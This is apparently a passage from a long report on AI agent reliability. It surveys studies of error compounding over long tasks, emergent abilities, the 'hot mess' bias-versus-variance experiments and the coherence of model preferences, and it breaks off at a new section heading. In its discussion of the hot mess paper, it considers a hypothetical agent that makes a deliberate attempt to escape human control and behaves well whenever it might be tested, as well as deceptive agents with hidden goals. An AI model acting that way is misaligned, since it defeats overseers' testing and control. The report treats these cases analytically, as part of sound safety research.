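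Other tests gave similar results. When METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the tasks to measure the limit of its abilities. Yet on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. By November METR (2026) judged a later version, Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but this comparison was also based on tasks with checkable answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

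Ramez Naam, who also argued that self-improvement would run down, thinks such results discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to models. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

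Naam's ratios overstate the conflict with METR's own measurements, because he compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from the models' scores on a separate index of capabilities. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than real work and need less background knowledge, and it expects horizons in different fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That shortfall is a serious reason to doubt that an agent will be able to run a year-long project as soon as METR's trend line reaches a year.

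Weak judgment is a separate problem from length, since a model can design a bad test in a few minutes. It may still limit long projects, because most include steps that call for judgment. Suppose an agent gets each of a project's 1,000 routine steps right 99.99% of the time, and each of its five decisions right 70% of the time. Its chance of completing the project is 0.905 × 0.168, or about 15%. Eliminating every routine error would raise this only to 17%, whereas making each decision 95% reliable would raise it to 70%.

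Judgment may be lagging because of how developers train models. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It noted that developers can check answers in those fields automatically and reward a model for correct ones. An agent can also check some of its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it crashes, but it has no comparable check on whether it chose the right question to study. LeCun's assumption that nothing corrects an answer once it goes wrong is therefore closer to the truth for such decisions than for code.

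### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The formula that explains why long plans fail can also explain why an ability can seem to appear suddenly as systems grow. Suppose a question has a ten-part answer, and a grader gives credit only if every part is right.

| Accuracy on each part | Answers with all ten parts right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
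| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 has made good progress, but its score barely rises. On a test of 100 such questions, a model at 0.5 would most likely get none right and would seem to lack the ability altogether. A model at 0.95 would get about 60 right.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many cases, such as multi-digit arithmetic, in which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. If stable planning were an ability of this kind, tests on today's systems might not help us predict when it will appear.

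Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests came from two scoring methods that gave no credit for a near miss. When they scored arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the jumps became steady improvement. With enough test questions, they could also see that small models already did better than chance.

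This explains most of the surprise, but the jump still matters. A bridge built from a design with nine correct parts out of ten may still fall down. If only a complete answer is useful, usefulness arrives abruptly, as a chain reaction does when a lump of uranium reaches its critical mass. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that the jump can still be predictable, because a test that gives credit for each correct part can reveal progress before the jump occurs.

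Long plans become feasible more gradually than the table may make it seem. To go from completing a plan 10% of the time to completing it 90% of the time, an agent must cut its error rate about 22-fold, whether the plan has a hundred steps or a million. If the error rate halved every 3.6 months, this would take about 16 months for either plan, though the longer one would reach 10% later.

Some jumps in performance may remain after the scoring is corrected. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, fell below a particular value, after which they improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used scores that gave partial credit. Because it depended on loss rather than the number of parameters, a small model trained for longer could reach it too.

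Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2025. They trained small models many times on simple tasks, changing only the random starting point. At some sizes, the models tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, with few results in between. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump, even though the share of models that learned the skill rose gradually with size. Large models are so expensive that developers seldom train the same one twice, which makes it hard to tell a real threshold from a lucky run.

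## Do the errors of more capable AI systems become less consistent?

An agent that fails half of its long tasks may make the same mistake at every attempt, or a different one each time. A superintelligent agent that always failed in the same way could be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If its failures varied, they would be more like accidents. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, so their failures are more likely to be accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal.

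### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tested the idea by asking people he knew to rank things. Fourteen took part, all of whom had a doctorate or were working on one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people sorted the 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked the entries.)

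The people judging intelligence had to consider how capable each entity was, regardless of how well it used its ability. Those judging coherence got one question in three versions: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as trying to maximise a single fixed utility function, or score; how well its behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals; and how far it is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". None of the judges knew the hypothesis, and none ranked the entries on both qualities.

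Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. AI models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures considered equally intelligent.

The rankers agreed closely about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the three versions of the question do not mean the same thing. Someone with several unrelated interests does not fit a single utility function, but need not be undermining any of those interests. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and suggested that people may see incoherence where they can't follow a clever animal's reasons, in which case a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone. The lists could also have created part of the pattern. The people and AI models on them had to be well known, and if either intelligence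 or coherence can make someone well known, a list of famous names will leave out most of those who have neither, which alone can make the two qualities look opposed.

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superhuman AI was unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. Gwern objected that people may well be less coherent than amoebas, but they still kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had partly allowed for this, writing that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability times the fraction it applies coherently. If total ability rises 100-fold while that fraction falls from 80% to 20%, effective ability still rises 25-fold.

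### Bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms of bias and variance, which researchers can measure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested that version in a set of experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

Suppose a person weighs 70 kilograms. One bathroom scale always shows 73, while another shows 67 half the time and 73 the other half. Both are wrong by 3 kilograms every time, so the average squared error is 9 for each. The scale that always shows 73 has only bias, the gap between its average reading and the truth. The other has only variance, the scatter of its readings around their own average. In general

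error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same errors at every attempt, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction. Statisticians usually measure variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave a single trained model the same question many times.

The measure describes what a model's errors are made of, and leaves out how large they are.

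| | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Model B has a hundredth of Model A's error and nine times its error-incoherence, but it is still steadier, because its variance is about an eleventh of A's. Its error-incoherence is higher because its squared bias is smaller by a much larger factor, 900. Squared bias and variance both shrink, unlike the load on Galileo's beam, so a model that kept improving this way would have no critical size.

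In software tasks, a program either passes a test or fails it. If an agent passes a given test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias squared is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent that has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt. An agent that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0, even if its program contains a different fault each time.

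### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models when they did the work in the summer of 2025, and the Qwen3 family. They used four main sets of tasks:

- GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.
- MMLU, which tests general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software.
- Questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

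Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues also varied the examples given before each question, using ten sets with three attempts each. Their main results on these tests use a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities instead of squares, but the version with squares gave a similar pattern.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, this share, called error-incoherence, rose with the number of actions the agent took. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable. They also left out sets of multiple-choice safety questions with no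 noticeable trend, which weakens that part of the evidence.

Models got more questions wrong when the questions required longer reasoning, so length may just reflect difficulty. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

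This rules out the simplest explanation, that the long attempts were all at harder questions, but not another suggested by a critic of the paper. On some questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

Hägele and colleagues found that telling a model to reason for longer made its errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4, and also improved accuracy. If long reasoning itself caused the inconsistency, the errors should have become less consistent. A likelier explanation is that a model reasons for unusually long when it can't find a way to solve the problem, which also makes its answers vary. In that case an unusually long chain of reasoning is a warning sign, and shortening it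 would not help.

Variance doesn't automatically account for more of the error on harder tasks, though another critic thought the whole trend was obvious because models make more mistakes on them and mistakes are random. If a model fails a hard test at every attempt, the failure counts entirely as bias. If the longest tasks had mostly been ones the agents could never do, error-incoherence would have fallen with length. It rose, so retrying after a failure was more likely to succeed on longer tasks.

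### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though that rise was noisy.

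On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in the Gemma3 family but not in Llama3. A critic writing as RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence in Gemma3 fell with size on the other four groups of questions. He thinks the rises in Qwen3 look like noise, and that the "Hot Mess" abstract picks out the cases where larger models did worse.

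Sohl-Dickstein replied that inconsistency clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three comparisons, and that only the results for language models are mixed. But one of those two is his own survey of opinion, and the other uses very small models that Hägele and colleagues trained on a single artificial task. For models that people use, the evidence supports only the milder claim that a larger model's errors are not reliably more consistent.

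In the artificial task, the models learned to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, curved fifty times as sharply in one direction as in another. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps down the bowl and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. They then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the bottom it ended up.

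Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over a long path. RobertM objects that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different objective. He seems to be right, since the small models lost the path partway down and stalled, and a model that gets stuck makes a consistent error without having the wrong objective.

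"Variance" also means something different in this experiment. It measures scatter across starting points rather than across repeated attempts, because the models always chose their most probable next symbol and would have followed the same path each time from the same point. Sohl-Dickstein defends small experiments by arguing that scaling laws for losses have often carried over from toy systems to large models. Those laws describe how much error remains, however, and there is much less evidence that the division of the error into bias and variance carries over.

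*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), another study of Qwen3, found a similar change in the make-up of error. It compared the probabilities that smaller models gave to each possible next token with those from the 32-billion-parameter model. As models grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, variance rose from 31% to 49% of the squared disagreement, although variance and the rest of the disagreement both shrank in absolute terms. The study measured variance between possible tokens at one point in a text, and the larger model it used for comparison can itself be wrong.

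Chakrabarti also looked at false statements in long answers. In the smallest model, a false statement was 1.08 times as likely after another false one as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". But the larger model was still less likely to follow one false statement with another. The chance of a false statement after a true one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one, which implies that the chance after a false one fell from about 80% to about 50%.

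Tests have given mixed results on whether more capable agents are more consistent from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared a few agents over five runs each and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

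Such comparisons can be unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for an agent called GPT-Sol and on 46% for one called Sonnet. But in a separate round of 87 tasks, which included those 50, Sonnet's results had varied on only 25%. The tests also count variation in successes and failures together, so they do not show what share of an agent's error is variance.

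### Averaging several attempts

Averaging reduces variance but does not change bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory.

Averaging repeated answers is an easy way to improve a model whose errors are mostly variance, but it helps very little if the model is consistently wrong. If Model B's answers are averaged in groups of nine, its variance falls from 0.0009 to 0.0001, and its total error falls by 80%. Model A's variance also falls to a ninth, but its total error falls by only about 9%, because most of it is bias.

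An agent acting in the world often can't average out its errors this way. It can draft a message nine times and compare the drafts, but averaging can't undo sending one to the wrong person. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, as uncorrected errors do in LeCun's argument about long answers.

### Are optimizers rare?

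Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule. The state is the text so far, and each new token changes it. An optimizer is a special kind of dynamical system whose steps keep improving its score on one fixed measure.

They write that systems that optimize a fixed measure form a set of "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems. A line drawn on a square is such a set. It contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has no chance of landing on it. They add that a more capable model has more possible states and actions, so it is even harder to constrain to act as an optimizer.

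RobertM quotes the AI model Claude Opus 4.5's reply that nearly every interesting property is just as rare. Systems that write grammatical English are a set of measure zero, as are systems that do arithmetic, yet language models do both. Developers train systems towards useful behaviour rather than choosing them at random, and RobertM adds that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can pursue difficult goals for a long time.

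Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the reply and said this was his point. Developers have to work for every useful property, and pursuing a goal consistently is a separate property from having the right goal. He wants to know which of them comes first in training. He also thinks companies train models to make fewer errors but put no meaningful pressure on how those errors divide between bias and variance.

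With that answer, the rarity of coherent systems no longer gives a reason to expect incoherence in particular. Systems that consistently pursue the intended goal are as rare as those that consistently pursue another one, so counting them cannot show which kind training reaches first. It also cannot show what happens as models grow, just as the fact that random heaps of stone almost never form arches does not determine how large an arch masons can build.

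In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues say that the number of constraints needed to keep a system moving towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of its state. A scaling argument would also need the rate at which training supplies constraints as models and data grow, and they give no figure for that.

### The word "incoherence"

The paper originally used "incoherence" for what it now mostly calls "error-incoherence." RobertM argued that readers would take the original term to mean muddled thinking or a lack of steady purpose. On this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model that is almost always right can score close to 1, or almost completely incoherent.

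An agent's behavior can also be inconsistent while its purpose stays the same. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, since an opponent could exploit any pattern. The player's moves and results therefore vary from game to game, even though the player is always trying to win.

One of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also listed two other kinds of coherence that the experiments had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The second matters a great deal for long plans, because an agent might choose a different wrong goal at each attempt and pursue it skilfully to the end, and its failures would still count as variance.

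Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper and the blog post. In the post, they replaced "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with a statement that scale does not imply that errors will be more coherent. They also changed the description of the results from evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents to "a piece of evidence" for this. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. He did not accept RobertM's criticisms of the paper itself. Its abstract still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

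### An agent with the wrong goal

RobertM's most important objection is that the size of a model's error matters more than how it divides between bias and variance. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high score should reassure anyone that it will not work against human interests. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued that it was not trained for would differ between copies and over time, so the harm would be less likely to add up.

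That is an advantage if the measured errors are a fair sample of the ones that matter, but they might not be. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks and makes 10,000 harmless random errors and one deliberate attempt to escape human control. If every error counts equally, the random ones make up 99.99% of the total. And if the agent behaves well whenever it might be under test, testers will never record the deliberate one.

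RobertM complains that the paper assumes away such deceptive agents. Sohl-Dickstein answers that they fit the framework, because a deceptive agent would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want, which is bias. This is correct by definition, but an experiment can detect the bias only if it includes a situation in which the agent acts on its hidden goal. A test with known right answers may not include one.

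The results have some bearing on Nate Soares's prediction that abilities will carry over to new situations better than aims do. If a highly competent system has the wrong aim, its failures should be consistent, because it knows how to get what it is after. Small systems sometimes fail this way. One agent that had learned to play a simple video game kept running to the right instead of getting the coin it was supposed to collect. Hägele and colleagues found that failures on long tasks are increasingly ones that another attempt might avoid, which suggests confusion more than a settled wrong aim. This is weak evidence against Soares, because he expects the change to come abruptly, in systems more capable than any they tested.

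The experiments also did not include training a model on the wrong goal, the most direct way to produce a consistently misdirected agent. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Better training can shrink the first gap but not the second, because a model that learns its training goal perfectly also learns any flaw in it. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a program has tests to pass.

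Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.0001 at every size, all of it from a flaw in the training goal, and each tenfold increase in size cuts the variance to a tenth.

| Size, compared with the smallest model | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

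Nearly all of the error in the two smallest models is variance, but in the largest model, more than nine tenths of the remaining error comes from the flaw in its training goal. A researcher who could test only the two smallest models might therefore expect larger ones to fail by accident too. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would dominate as models become more capable, and they want more research on whether training rewards what developers intend.

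## Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Preference coherence is the degree to which choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Measuring error-incoherence requires a right answer to compare a model's attempts with, but researchers can study preference coherence using questions for which nobody can supply one, such as which painting to save from a fire, because a model's answers to many such questions can still contradict each other. Some theorists expect more capable agents to have more coherent preferences, because contradictory preferences can leave an agent worse off.

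### Paying to go in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for $20, and she accepts because she prefers C. She pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

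A candidate who saw the whole series coming might refuse the first swap. Philosophers had already designed a money pump that works on agents who plan by reasoning backwards from the last offer, but only if those agents would still expect to act rationally later after making an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoided this assumption with a series in which, at every offer, backward reasoning favours a move that ends the series.

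Many writers on AI safety have concluded from such cases that a sufficiently capable agent will not throw away things it values. They argue that its choices will therefore fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and that it will act as if it were maximizing its expected score, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this conclusion rules out almost no behaviour. For any behaviour, someone can write a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function. So does the dean's victim, if the function scores her whole history of swaps and not just her final contract. The money pump argument therefore cannot prove that a capable agent will pursue goals in the world.

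In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found that none of them establishes the general conclusion. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, states that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it does not mention exploitation.

One of the axioms, completeness, requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg came with a dollar. If she had been exactly indifferent, the dollar would have made her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

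An agent with such a gap might swap the egg and dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive (whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) and it knows which offers are coming, the policy never makes it act against a preference. The dean's victim could follow the policy too, but after giving up A for C, she would have to turn down B even though she prefers B to C.

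In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson designed money pumps for all four axioms, but the ones for the three axioms other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility.

The best reply to both critics concedes that coherence arguments are not a proof. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that they still imply a pressure toward such behavior. An agent that cares about outcomes and notices itself paying to go in a circle has a reason to change. Training can apply the same pressure even if the agent notices nothing, because developers who reward results will give a lower score to a path that costs $60 and ends where it began. They have no reason to reward a system for valuing the circle itself, so most of Shah's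 strange utility functions are unlikely to result from training.

This reply is convincing about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't establish how capable a system must be before its preferences form a consistent ranking, or whether they ever fully will.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models have more coherent preferences, using 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally repeated each question ten times, and they presented the two outcomes in both orders.

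Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection, then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated scores and had appeared in few comparisons. A chess tournament organiser likewise learns more by matching players of similar strength.

They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The spread allows for a model that does not always give the same answer. For outcomes x and y,

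chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the number in brackets. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a σ² of 0.5, so the square root is 1. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B and B over C 84% of the time each, and A over C 98% of the time.

A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted values on choices they had left out of the fit. A model with the candidate's preferences would do badly on this test. If the first average is higher than the second and the second is higher than the third, the third cannot be higher than the first, so the fit must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

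The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models than for less capable ones. Mazeika and colleagues also drew outcomes three at a time and estimated how often the preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from a model that chose by coin toss. A money pump could still exploit the remaining cycles. Five hundred outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so a 1% rate would leave about 200,000 cycles.

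"Largest" is imprecise here because Mazeika and colleagues plotted most of these trends against scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The trends therefore relate coherence to ability, which better training can raise without adding parameters.

A good fit shows that one ranking summarises most of a model's choices, but not how the model came to have that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also had more similar utilities, and suggested that the models had learned them from overlapping training text. If so, larger models may have fewer cyclic preferences because they have learned a common human ranking more accurately, and the losses that such preferences can cause may have had little to do with it. Many of the comparisons were also easy. For example, any model that has learned what an asteroid impact is can rank one below a kayak.

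The fit also depends on how researchers treat a model that always picks the same letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always answering "A" was its way of expressing indifference, and they counted such pairs as 50–50. This made the fits markedly more accurate. But by Thornley's test, researchers would have to offer GPT-4o slightly more money, such as $3,001, to tell whether it was indifferent or had a preferential gap.

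### A hundred ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test much like adding the dollar. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six variants formed a ladder, differing in one property such as the quality of a gift. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 passed.

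Ajayi and colleagues set every version against the same 30 comparison statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. One ladder and one comparison statement give a curve of seven win rates, each the share of answers in which the model chose the ladder's version. As the versions get better, the win rate should never fall. The researchers give these two examples:

| Version | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
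|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model chose version 5 slightly less often than version 4, although version 5 is better. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that passed.

The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Ajayi and colleagues tested all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and on. A curve has six steps from one version to the next, so the chance of getting each step right would be the sixth root of the score if the steps were independent. The last two columns of the table use the formula for long tasks, pⁿ.

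| Model | Curves passing, reasoning off | Curves passing, reasoning on | Implied accuracy per step, off | Implied accuracy per step, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 86% | 91% |

The middle-sized model did best in both conditions, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Other families showed no clearer pattern. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older model with 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised Opus 4.6's score from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest of all, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

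Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's preferences more coherent. That is a guess from three sizes of one model, which may differ in other aspects of their training too. GLM-4.5 gives stronger evidence that training matters. A version that had only learned to predict text scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for the finished model. (The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the researchers worked out the early version's choices from its probabilities and did not collect written answers.)

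When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose directly between two versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, so its low score on the curves can't be explained by an inability to tell which versions were better.

The pass rates can still mislead, because a flat curve passes. A model that ignored the ladder and let the comparison statement decide every choice would score 100%. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat on average, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them had a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. In GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning cut that share from 82% to 70%, and the share fell similarly in the other two sizes. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves.

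The ladders are another possible source of error. In one check, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed at every step, and Ajayi and colleagues did not reject the 115 with inconclusive results. Scores for single topics are even less reliable. The researchers report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, perhaps because people disagree about these in the training text, but the test had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

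### How both results can be right

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fit with seven recent models and four sets of outcomes, about religions, animals, countries and policies. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the fitted utilities predicted 94.3% of the choices left out of the fit. On the ladders, the same model scored 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it.

These figures are closer than they look. The 94.3% is an average over single choices, whereas a curve passes only if all six steps are right. If each step independently had a 94.3% chance of being right, about 70% of curves would pass. The steps are also small, which makes them harder to get right. Similarly, a chess rating list can predict most games between randomly drawn players even if many neighbours on the list are in the wrong order.

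Chance could make the ladder test even harder to pass. If the 20 answers at each point were independent, a model whose true win rates exactly matched the passing curve would fail more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues largely avoided this by setting the models to give their most probable answer every time, so repeated answers rarely differed.

Some of the failures are still real contradictions. Suppose a model prefers version 5 to version 4 when it sees them together. If it also chooses version 4 over the comparison statement, and the comparison statement over version 5, it has the same circular preferences as the job candidate. A dip from 0.50 to 0.48 does not show such a cycle, and neither does an erratic choice between two things the model cannot rank, since a slightly better version need not close a preferential gap. The pass rate counts all of these as failures, so it overstates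 how many of a model's preferences a trader could exploit.

The two studies also covered different ranges of ability. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which often fail at simple tasks. The smallest model on the ladders had 3 billion, and most were far more capable than anything available in early 2025. Coherence could easily rise with size until models become competent, then depend little on size after that.

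The replication fits that reading. The fit predicted 93.6% of the choices made by its smallest open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% of those made by DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 70 times as large. Across all seven models, the averages ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%. On this evidence, a model needs some minimum ability to have coherent preferences, but that minimum is low and models passed it some time ago. Beyond it, training and reasoning seem to matter more than the number of parameters.

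### From stated choices to actions

A model loses nothing by picking "A" over "B" in a questionnaire, whereas the candidate lost $60. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing real decisions by asking open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save if it could save only one, though the models were still only stating a choice. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. More capable models again did better, but even they often named something else.

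*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found what its subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap". A ranking that predicts 94% of a model's stated choices may therefore poorly predict what the model will work for.

The ranking can also change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences among countries shifted with the context in which it was deployed. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put a long software log before them, but none of these changes altered the model's role.

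If an agent has a consistent ranking within each context but the rankings differ, it would appear coherent when tested in any one context. A trader who could reach it in two contexts might still take its money by charging it for a swap in the first and for the reverse swap in the second.

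## Do an agent's goals stay fixed as it runs longer and grows more capable?

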